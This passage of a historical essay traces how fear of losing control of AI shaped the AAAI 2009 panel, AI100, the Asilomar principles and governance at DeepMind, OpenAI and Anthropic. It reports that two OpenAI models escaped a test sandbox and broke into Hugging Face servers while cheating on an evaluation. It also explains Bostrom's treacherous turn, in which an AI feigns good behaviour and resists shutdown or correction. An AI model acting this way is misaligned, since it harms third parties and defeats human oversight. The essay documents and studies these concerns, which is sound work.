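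The interim report does not give those reasons. It contains no argument against an intelligence explosion, no estimate of its probability, and no count of how many members were sceptical. The remark about disappointing progress is the closest it comes to a reason. Slow progress is a decent reason to think that loss of control is not near, but Horvitz had asked the panel about the long term, and a field can progress slowly for decades and then speed up.

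The members also agreed less than the word "overall" suggests. In Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported a chat with McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup on control. McAllester said that the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that they would notice this when automated help systems became helpful. He expected what he called an AI chain reaction, in effect Good's intelligence explosion, to come later. Fortnow disagreed because he believed that people think in ways that computers never can.

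Despite its scepticism, the panel saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Verification means checking in advance, by mathematical proof if possible, that a system will stay within set limits. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" that separated its different versions, so that researchers could work out how likely and how dangerous each one was. The panel could support this research while doubting the catastrophe, because verification also helps with ordinary failures and a small chance of a very bad outcome can justify some research. The public message did not convey this support.

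The other two subgroups had a longer list of concrete problems, including how to protect privacy, how a system might explain its reasoning and uncertainty, and how control should pass smoothly between a machine and a person. They asked who would be liable if an autonomous system made a serious mistake in choosing a medical treatment or a military target. They also worried about machines that appear to care for people but feel nothing, and about malware that learns about its victims and then acts in secret. Fear of runaway machines helped bring the researchers together, but these two subgroups worked mainly on other problems, most of which are now standard in AI ethics.

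A final report apparently never appeared, though the New York Times had reported that one was expected later in 2009. In a reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2012) still described the final version as not yet issued, and AAAI's page for the panel links only to the chairs' report and some slides. In one of two comments published with the reprint, the computer scientist Itamar Arel thought that the panel's outlook reflected disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and that simply dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He mentioned deep learning, then a niche field, as one promising line of work. Vinge, in the other comment, was more sympathetic and agreed with the panel about improving collaboration between people and machines. He thought that this and continued discussion were the most important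 steps toward a good outcome.

### The front-page story

Panel members first presented their work publicly on 15 July 2009, at an AI conference in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) announced the one-hour session. Eleven days after the session, before the chairs had published anything, The New York Times ran the story on its front page.

According to the article's headline, scientists worried that machines might outsmart man. The opening described researchers as "impressed and alarmed" and debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. A photo caption presented a robot as possibly a servant now and a master later. The chairs' report, however, contains no proposal to limit research, and its tone is one of "deep enthusiasm and optimism". Fortnow thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction.

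Even so, the reporter's story had a basis in the meeting. He wrote that the participants generally discounted centralized superintelligences and thought HAL was a long way off, but he also raised the idea, seemingly from Horvitz, that some research might need a high-security laboratory. He gave more space to robots that kill than the chairs later did, and described a threat to jobs that they left out. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told the reporter that the meeting had made him want to speak out more, though he singled out the amount of personal data that companies and others collect rather than the dangers Joy had described. The panel wanted to move public attention from runaway machines to problems like data collection, but its first major press coverage did nearly the opposite.

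### A study for a hundred years

Horvitz decided that the panel's questions were too large for one study and proposed a century-long programme. Stanford University accepted the idea in 2014. A standing committee oversees the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, and recruits a new panel every five years to report on the state of the field. The committee's current chair, Sheila McIlraith, was a member of the 2009 panel.

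Horvitz's founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), traced the programme directly to the AAAI panel. Loss of control is one of its 18 topics, alongside privacy, democracy, warfare, jobs and neuroscience. Horvitz asked whether loss of control is possible, how it might come about, and what people could do to make it less likely. He wrote that anxieties need addressing "even if they are unwarranted". Studies could reduce these anxieties by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible or by pointing to ways of preventing them.

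Both purposes therefore remain, and their relative weight depends on the subject. On loss of control, the 2009 panel mainly offered reassurance, since it proposed a public message and never published the reasons behind it. On privacy, liability and malware, it was clearly inquiring. The memo made loss of control somewhat more a matter of inquiry, because researchers who return to a question every five years can change their answer. But Horvitz expected the harm from delays in using AI, in hospitals for example, to keep outweighing the concerns. He also listed, as a topic for study, the possibility that anxiety about control would slow or stop important research. AI researchers naturally wanted to avoid that, and although this interest does not make their scepticism wrong, it is a reason to want their arguments published.

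In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the panel's members had seen no great urgency and had found outside warnings too alarmist. By then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear. Neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the 1980s, had started to work once engineers had several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman noted that this advance had not been predicted, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. He proposed safeguards like those the panel had favoured, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a second AI to monitor it.

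The first AI100 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), showed little of this urgency. Peter Stone, another member of the 2009 panel, chaired the group that wrote it. The group concentrated on what AI might do in a typical North American city, in areas such as transport, health care and policing, and found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They were right, but Horvitz had asked harder questions in his memo, about whether loss of control is possible and how it might happen. The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), had a chapter on the most pressing dangers, which covered excessive faith in technical solutions, statistical judgements in criminal justice, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine. The AI100 programme grew partly out of the fear of losing control of AI, but its first two reports were mostly about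 AI ethics.

### The 2009 judgement in 2026

The third report came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University chaired its 12-person panel. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel warned that readers would find the report already out of date. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists 12 main conclusions, including that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", while existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. AAAI had meanwhile held another presidential panel, with 24 researchers. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), it covered 17 topics and this time produced a final report. That report (AAAI, 2025) covers ethics and safety together in one chapter and artificial general intelligence in another.

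In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to cheat on an evaluation, and nobody had told them to break in, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, counts this among "significant loss of control events" that are already happening. The 2009 panel had doubted *large-scale* loss of control, and an intrusion that ended after about two and a half days falls short of the stricter definitions of loss of control. The panel's judgement therefore still holds as literally worded, and it was also correct as a forecast for the next five or ten years.

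The advice to spread the word that radical outcomes were unlikely has held up much worse. As far as the published record shows, it depended on the pace of the field, which by Selman's account changed within about five years. It would have been more careful to say that researchers saw no near-term danger, did not know about the longer term, and disagreed among themselves.

The panel was much better at foreseeing misuse and everyday harms. Its members had asked what a criminal could do with software that imitates a human voice, and fraudsters now clone voices for scams and extortion. Infobae reports that Americans lost almost $21 billion to online fraud and crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, and that the new AI100 panel attributes much of the increase to AI. The new panel also warns about toys and chatbots that simulate affection for children, a concern similar to what Waltz's subgroup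 discussed in 2009.

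## The 2015 open letter and the Asilomar principles

When the AAAI panel advised researchers to reassure the public, a few people outside the profession were already working full time on the danger it had discounted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He originally wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible, but within a few years he came to think it would be dangerous unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, closely resembled the association Good had proposed in 1970. It published mostly outside academic journals, and most AI researchers ignored it.

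University research centres made the worry more respectable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Tallinn then joined the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three others in founding the Future of Life Institute in March 2014. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk advised both CSER and the new institute. The founders of both wanted to reduce existential risks, including the risk from AI, so the fear almost certainly helped to create these organisations.

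### Bostrom's argument and the famous warnings

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave outsiders a book-length argument to dispute. The book starts from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Bostrom argued that if a system rises quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, the first project to get there might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to dominate the world before any rival catches up.

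The machine's goals would determine how it used that power. Bostrom argued in his orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and its intelligence would only make it better at producing them. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, it would also have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

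Bostrom argued that good test results from a weak AI system prove little about whether its goals are safe. A weak system that understands its situation would behave well, because good behaviour gets it released, and would pursue its bad goal once nobody could stop it. He called this the "treacherous turn". In a passage quoted in *It's Not the AI* (2025), he said that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, and "our fate would be sealed". He concluded that people must solve the control problem in advance and get it right the first time.

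Wiener had worried mainly about machines that act too fast for anyone to interfere, but Bostrom gave a reason why the machine itself would block interference. His argument depends heavily on AI becoming more capable quickly. If that takes many years and several companies keep pace with each other, people will see failures in systems too weak to do lasting damage and can learn from them. The treacherous turn is still a problem, because a developer with ten well-behaved generations cannot be sure the eleventh will behave well. The orthogonality thesis is plausible, but it shows only that a clever machine could have terrible goals, not that training is likely to produce them.

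Most people heard much shorter warnings. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster and people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. This is a short version of Good's argument. Critics often pointed out that neither man was an AI researcher. But Musk was very rich, and his recommendation is direct evidence that he had Bostrom's argument in mind a few months before he started funding research.

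### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. It invited academic and industry AI researchers, safety researchers, lawyers and economists. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom spoke about research on superintelligence safety, and Michael Osborne presented his work with Carl Frey on how automation would affect employment.

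The institute released an open letter on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signers, including all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel, signed, as did Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in deep learning. They signed alongside Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hawking and Musk. AAAI's magazine printed the letter, and its editor's note (2015) put the number of signatures at nearly 7,000.

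So many people could agree because the text was mild. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) describes the potential benefits of AI as huge, mentions disease and poverty, and recommends research on how to avoid "potential pitfalls", without listing any. Its strongest statement is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. This was deliberate. Bloomberg reported that Tegmark wanted common ground between people who saw superintelligence as an existential risk and people like Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought one-sided coverage was harming the field's reputation.

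The press was less restrained. The institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), lists coverage in 13 outlets. The BBC's headline said that experts had pledged to "rein in AI research", although the letter recommended expanding it. New Scientist described a letter "detailing AI danger", though the letter contained no such details. CIO's headline, *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, was calm, but the line underneath mentioned concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". The Guardian was closer to the text, reporting a call for research to avoid "pitfalls". Journalists had some excuse, since Hawking and Musk, the two most famous signers, had been talking about the end of humanity only weeks before. Most of the alarming headlines are fair summaries of what these two believed, but they describe the letter poorly.

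The details were in a longer document with the same title, which the institute attached to the letter. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) divided the research into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term part covers jobs and inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and the professional ethics of computer scientists. It also sets out four technical problems:

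- Verification: did I build the system right?
- Validity: did I build the right system?
- Security: can somebody manipulate it?
- Control: if I built it wrong, can I fix it?

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates validity with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot would empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor.

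The long-term part covers the same four problems for systems that might outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Here, control includes the possibility that a system will resist shutdown. Russell and colleagues recommended work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction, and on containers for systems whose behaviour nobody can guarantee. This presented loss of control as a harder version of an ordinary engineering problem, which was probably the best way to interest engineers in it.

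Russell and colleagues argued that few researchers would confidently call the probability of superintelligence negligible, though they did not claim that it was coming. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A modest research budget is justified in the same way as insuring a home against an unlikely fire. The comparison is imperfect, because insurers know how often houses burn down and a policy reliably pays out, whereas research may find nothing useful. It still supports a modest budget, which is all they asked for. It would not justify stopping AI research, because that would have large downsides and the decision would depend heavily on how probable superintelligence is.

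Russell and colleagues also quoted the 2009 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its support for more research on unexpected behaviour. Their research agenda, published in the profession's own magazine, cites at least six technical reports from MIRI, an organisation that most of the profession had ignored. Even so, some people called the agenda "anti-AI", a label that Russell and colleagues vigorously rejected.

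### What Musk's money bought

Musk announced a gift of $10 million on 15 January 2015, four days after the letter came out. The Future of Life Institute would distribute the money. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, Musk said that AI safety was important and that he wanted to support research "aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity".

The Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects in its first round of grants, an average of roughly $190,000 each. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. MIRI received $250,000 to study how to align superintelligent systems with human interests. Other grants paid for work on systems that learn what people want by watching them, programs that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI, and keeping weapons under meaningful human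 control.

The sums were small compared with commercial spending; Google had reportedly paid at least $400 million for DeepMind the year before. But the gift is strong evidence that the fear had an effect, because a donor who had publicly compared AI to nuclear weapons gave the money to an institute whose purpose was to prevent existential risks. The recipients spent a good part of it on work on explanation, employment and weapons, which AI ethics researchers would also consider part of their field.

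### The 23 principles

In January 2017 the institute brought its grantees to Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009, for a two-day workshop. The institute says a conference of two and a half days followed, with more than 100 participants. *Participants & Attendees* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) lists Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. For a debate on superintelligence, Tegmark put Selman on a panel with Kurzweil, whose predictions had helped to prompt the 2009 inquiry. The panel, recorded in Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017), also included Bostrom, Musk, Russell and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

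*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes how the principles were developed. The organisers collected proposals from existing reports and condensed them into a list. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the list, added several principles, and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then asked all the participants how much they supported each version, and kept only principles that at least 90% supported. Patrick Lin, an ethicist who attended, told Gizmodo (in an article excerpted by Stanford CIS) that this was "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity".

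The final list, *Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Control appears in both the ethics and longer-term groups. Under principle 10, highly autonomous systems should have goals that people can be sure will match human values, and under principle 16, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The longer-term principles go further, and principle 21 refers to "catastrophic or existential risks". Principle 22 would require strict safety and control measures for systems that could rapidly become more capable or more numerous by improving or copying themselves, a rule that addresses Good's intelligence explosion. Principle 23 would allow superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

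Principles 12 and 13 cover personal privacy. Under principles 14 and 15, AI should benefit as many people as possible, and everybody should share in the prosperity it creates. Principle 8 requires an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision to provide an explanation that a competent human authority can check. The principles cover fairness much less. Principle 11 includes human dignity, rights and cultural diversity, but none of the 23 principles mentions bias or discrimination, which by 2017 were among the best-documented problems with AI.

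The 90% rule favored wording that people with opposite views could accept. Under principle 21, efforts to prevent a risk must be "commensurate with their expected impact", so someone who thinks the risk is zero can sign and do nothing. Principle 16 protects the decision to delegate but not the ability to take a task back later, which is what people fear losing in a gradual handover. Some of the long-term principles are more strongly worded, though. Nearly all the principles use "should", and only three use "must", including the ones on existential risk and self-improvement.

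Researchers who signed the principles still disagreed about what they had accepted. Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist, but disliked the implication that superhuman AI was near. He worried more about job losses and about a terrorist programming an AI to kill than about an AI deciding to kill on its own. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied, in effect, that safety researchers should prepare for the worst case, as cryptographers do, because nothing is lost if they are wrong. But preparation takes money and attention that could go to Weld's problems. Anca Dragan of Berkeley described a worry much closer to Wiener's. She expected robots to optimize whatever people told them to, rather than revolt, so people needed to give them the right objective.

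More than 5,700 people have signed the principles. California's legislature endorsed them in a non-binding resolution in 2018. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, describes a second resolution that legislators proposed in 2023.

### The wave of guidelines

The Asilomar list was an early example of a fashion. For *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), three researchers in Zurich collected 84 documents with ethical principles for AI, 88% of which had come out after 2016. Companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. The researchers sorted the contents into eleven principles:

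| Principle | Documents (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

Loss of control is not one of the eleven principles, so the study gives no count for it. It may be included under non-maleficence, which covers safety and precaution, but Jobin and colleagues report that the documents mostly understood harm as discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. The closest of the rarer meanings they list are a loss of skills, which is part of the handover worry, and the risk that technology will outpace regulation. The French data protection authority's report was about the ethics of algorithms in general, despite its title, *How can humans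 keep the upper hand?*

Two smaller comparisons looked for the long-term fear directly. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) searched 27 sets of principles for keywords on ten topics, including artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Most sets had nothing on that topic, and the paper recommended that future ones include long-term planning. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 guidelines and found privacy, accountability and fairness in 17 each, and human oversight, control or auditing in 12. Hagendorff wrote that none of the 21 discussed existential threats.

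That last claim is wrong, because the Asilomar principles are in his sample. Hagendorff ignored isolated mentions in long documents, but he made an exception for guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions. The Asilomar list has 646 words by his count, so principle 21 should have qualified. He is still right that the guidelines of these years were about present harms, apart from a few documents by people already worried about superintelligence.

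The fear may have influenced the guidelines less visibly. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) conjectures that popular stories about artificial general intelligence, including those of Bostrom and Tegmark, encouraged people to see AI as new moral territory that needed its own principles. Jobin and colleagues mention more ordinary fears as background to the guidelines, namely lost jobs, malicious use, bias and a lack of accountability. The Asilomar principles were early and famous enough to serve as a model for the *form* of later lists, but most later drafters left out the part about superintelligence.

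### The critics and the replies

Many AI researchers thought the warnings were speculation. Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that a better comparison was a plan to move everybody to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. Russell's comparison was the better one, because companies were already spending large sums to make AI as capable as possible. Hagendorff wrote that the fear was more common among people without technical experience, such as Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates, while "real" experts found the idea of strong AI rather absurd. The letter that Hinton and Bengio signed in 2015 was too mild to contradict Hagendorff, but in 2023 both signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear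 war.

Another criticism is that the principles served the people who signed them. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) argues that the institute used the Asilomar name to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority. It also argues that the institute kept the public out and left companies in charge of the rules. The conference was invitation-only, and leading critics of present-day AI, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, neither attended nor signed.

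The history of Asilomar supports them on this point. According to Blue and Hogan, participants at a follow-up meeting in 2000 concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Paul Berg, who organized the original meeting, wrote in 2008 that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". In 2017, several people at Asilomar were running the companies that the principles were supposed to guide. The 23 principles include no call for a law and designate no one to check compliance. Hagendorff's complaint that industry guidelines suggest to legislators that self-government is enough therefore applies here too.

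The Future of Life Institute later called for a pause in training the most powerful systems and a ban on developing superintelligence. Neither would help a company that wants to build superintelligence, so the charge that the organisers were working for industry is harder to defend. Blue and Hogan also exaggerate in describing the conference as focused on doomsday speculation. By their own account, the sessions covered jobs, income and law as well as superintelligence, and only five of the 23 principles are in the long-term group.

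The most practical objection came from Weld, who argued that talk of superintelligence would distract people from nearer problems. This clearly did not happen in the guidelines, since 68 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied discussed justice or fairness and hardly any dealt with machines that escape control. Counting guidelines cannot rule out distraction elsewhere, such as in newspapers or donors' choices.

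## Ethics boards and safety promises inside AI companies

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who both attended the 2017 Asilomar conference, helped run organisations that had already set up special arrangements for controlling AI. Dario Amodei, who also attended, later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which made the most detailed promises of the three organisations. All three had founders who feared losing control of AI, and all came to depend on owners or investors who expected a return.

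### DeepMind's ethics board

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders insisted on an ethics board. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported the agreement on the day of the sale. *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* (Lin and Selinger, 2014) asked what worried DeepMind so much, and whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction.

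Outsiders have learned little about the board since. The Guardian repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google about it and got one on-the-record answer, in January 2016, when Hassabis said the board had met and discussed confidential matters. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes a meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, after which Musk thought the board was a sham. A 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, *DeepMind and Google*, says that a contract gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind might build, and that all three founders were members. If so, the founders had a legal right, but only over a technology that did not exist yet. Google controlled everything else, including the budget.

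DeepMind's managers asked for more independence, proposing a partial spin-out or a legal structure like those of non-profit groups. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Google ended the talks in April 2021. Google had paid a high price for DeepMind and was still covering its losses, which reached £477 million in 2019, so it had little reason to give the unit away. Instead, a board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and Google DeepMind (2023) announced an internal Scientific Board to oversee the direction of research.

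Fear of losing control of AI probably led to the ethics board, since the founders demanded it and the reported contract was about AGI. But there is no public evidence that the board ever changed a decision.

### OpenAI's charter and its board

Musk's distrust of Google helped lead to the creation of OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman emailed him that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is better evidence of motive than OpenAI's public launch announcement because it was private and written about six months earlier. Earlier that year Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

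The founders also feared what one person might do with AI. In a 2017 email that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever said the goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" under someone like Hassabis or Musk. A non-profit seemed to help with both fears, because nobody could own the result and no investor could press for an unsafe release.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The promise would typically take effect when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival's values were acceptable and how close it was to AGI, so no outsider could enforce the promise.

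OpenAI has never publicly applied the clause. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded over safety, was the obvious candidate, but helping it would have meant giving up a very valuable business. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer included the promise, although the charter was still online in June. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a shift from safety toward the economic benefits of AI. Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. Sharing it addresses the fear of a dictatorship, but makes a system that nobody can control harder to stop.

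OpenAI had also limited investors' profits. In 2019, when it needed billions of dollars for computing power, it set up a company controlled by the non-profit and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that without a cap, the company might chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

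On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". A board that took the risk of catastrophe seriously might well have to accept that outcome, but many of the employees owned a stake in the company.

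It is unclear how much Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI had to do with safety. A law firm that reviewed it for the company found that it came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but couldn't keep him out, because the staff and Microsoft could take most of the company's value elsewhere.

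In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a "superalignment" team, which was to find a way to control superintelligence within four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got the promised computing power. Outsiders couldn't check this because OpenAI did not publish how it divided computing power between projects.

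In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public mission alongside profit, and removed its cap on returns. The non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed this on the conditions that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions and that a safety committee can stop a release. These are probably the most enforceable promises OpenAI has made, since public officials can go to court over them.

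The press paid more attention to the wording of the mission. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. Willison (2026) compared the versions in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that the 2024 text had shrunk to a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The 2018 charter had already stated the mission in almost the same words, so the deletion of "safely" means less than it seems to.

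### How Anthropic's scaling policy worked

In Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, Anthropic's founders said they had left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. They gave the power to elect a majority of the board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside experts with only a limited financial interest in the company's success. The trust kept this power after Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026).

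In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind. It was about catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These might come from misuse or from a model that acted against the intentions of its developers, so fear of losing control is one of the policy's two stated reasons. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The procedure went roughly like this:

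1. Define a dangerous capability in advance. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.
2. List the safeguards for that level. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security that criminal groups were unlikely to break. Before releasing one, it needed leading experts to try to get catastrophic help from the model, and fail.
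3. Test for the capability every three months, and whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold.
4. If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, pause training until they were, or until further analysis showed that it was a false alarm.

Anthropic wanted its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the computing power at which a model would become dangerous. If that level were 600 units, the tests would trigger at 100. In the worst case, the company would test at 99 units, find nothing, and test again at 396, still short of 600. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock it away and consider deleting it.

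Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But the company ran the tests and judged the results itself, and no customer or government could make it stop. It could also rewrite the policy if its board approved after consulting the trust.

The company soon changed the parts about loss of control. In October 2024 it decided that an early ability to self-replicate would no longer trigger stronger safeguards, only more testing, because it had concluded that such models were not dangerous enough to need the stronger safeguards. It added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research, the first step in Good's intelligence explosion. It also admitted some small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late.

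The rules about misuse had more effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The same month, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

### The end of the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. For example, protecting against theft by the most capable states would probably require help from national security agencies.

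Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

This is a serious argument, but any company in the race could use it, including the careless ones. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a pause might have been a credible signal that helped get governments to act, but they largely accept the company's argument about competition. They also report another of Anthropic's reasons, which is that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold,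 because doing so could seriously hurt the company. That is true, but it is also a reason to let someone else decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Two weeks before changing its policy, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had addressed the risk of misaligned models. The new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic says it had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind when it changed the promise.

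Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, when it has a clear lead in building a very capable model and when all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic expects. The company later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

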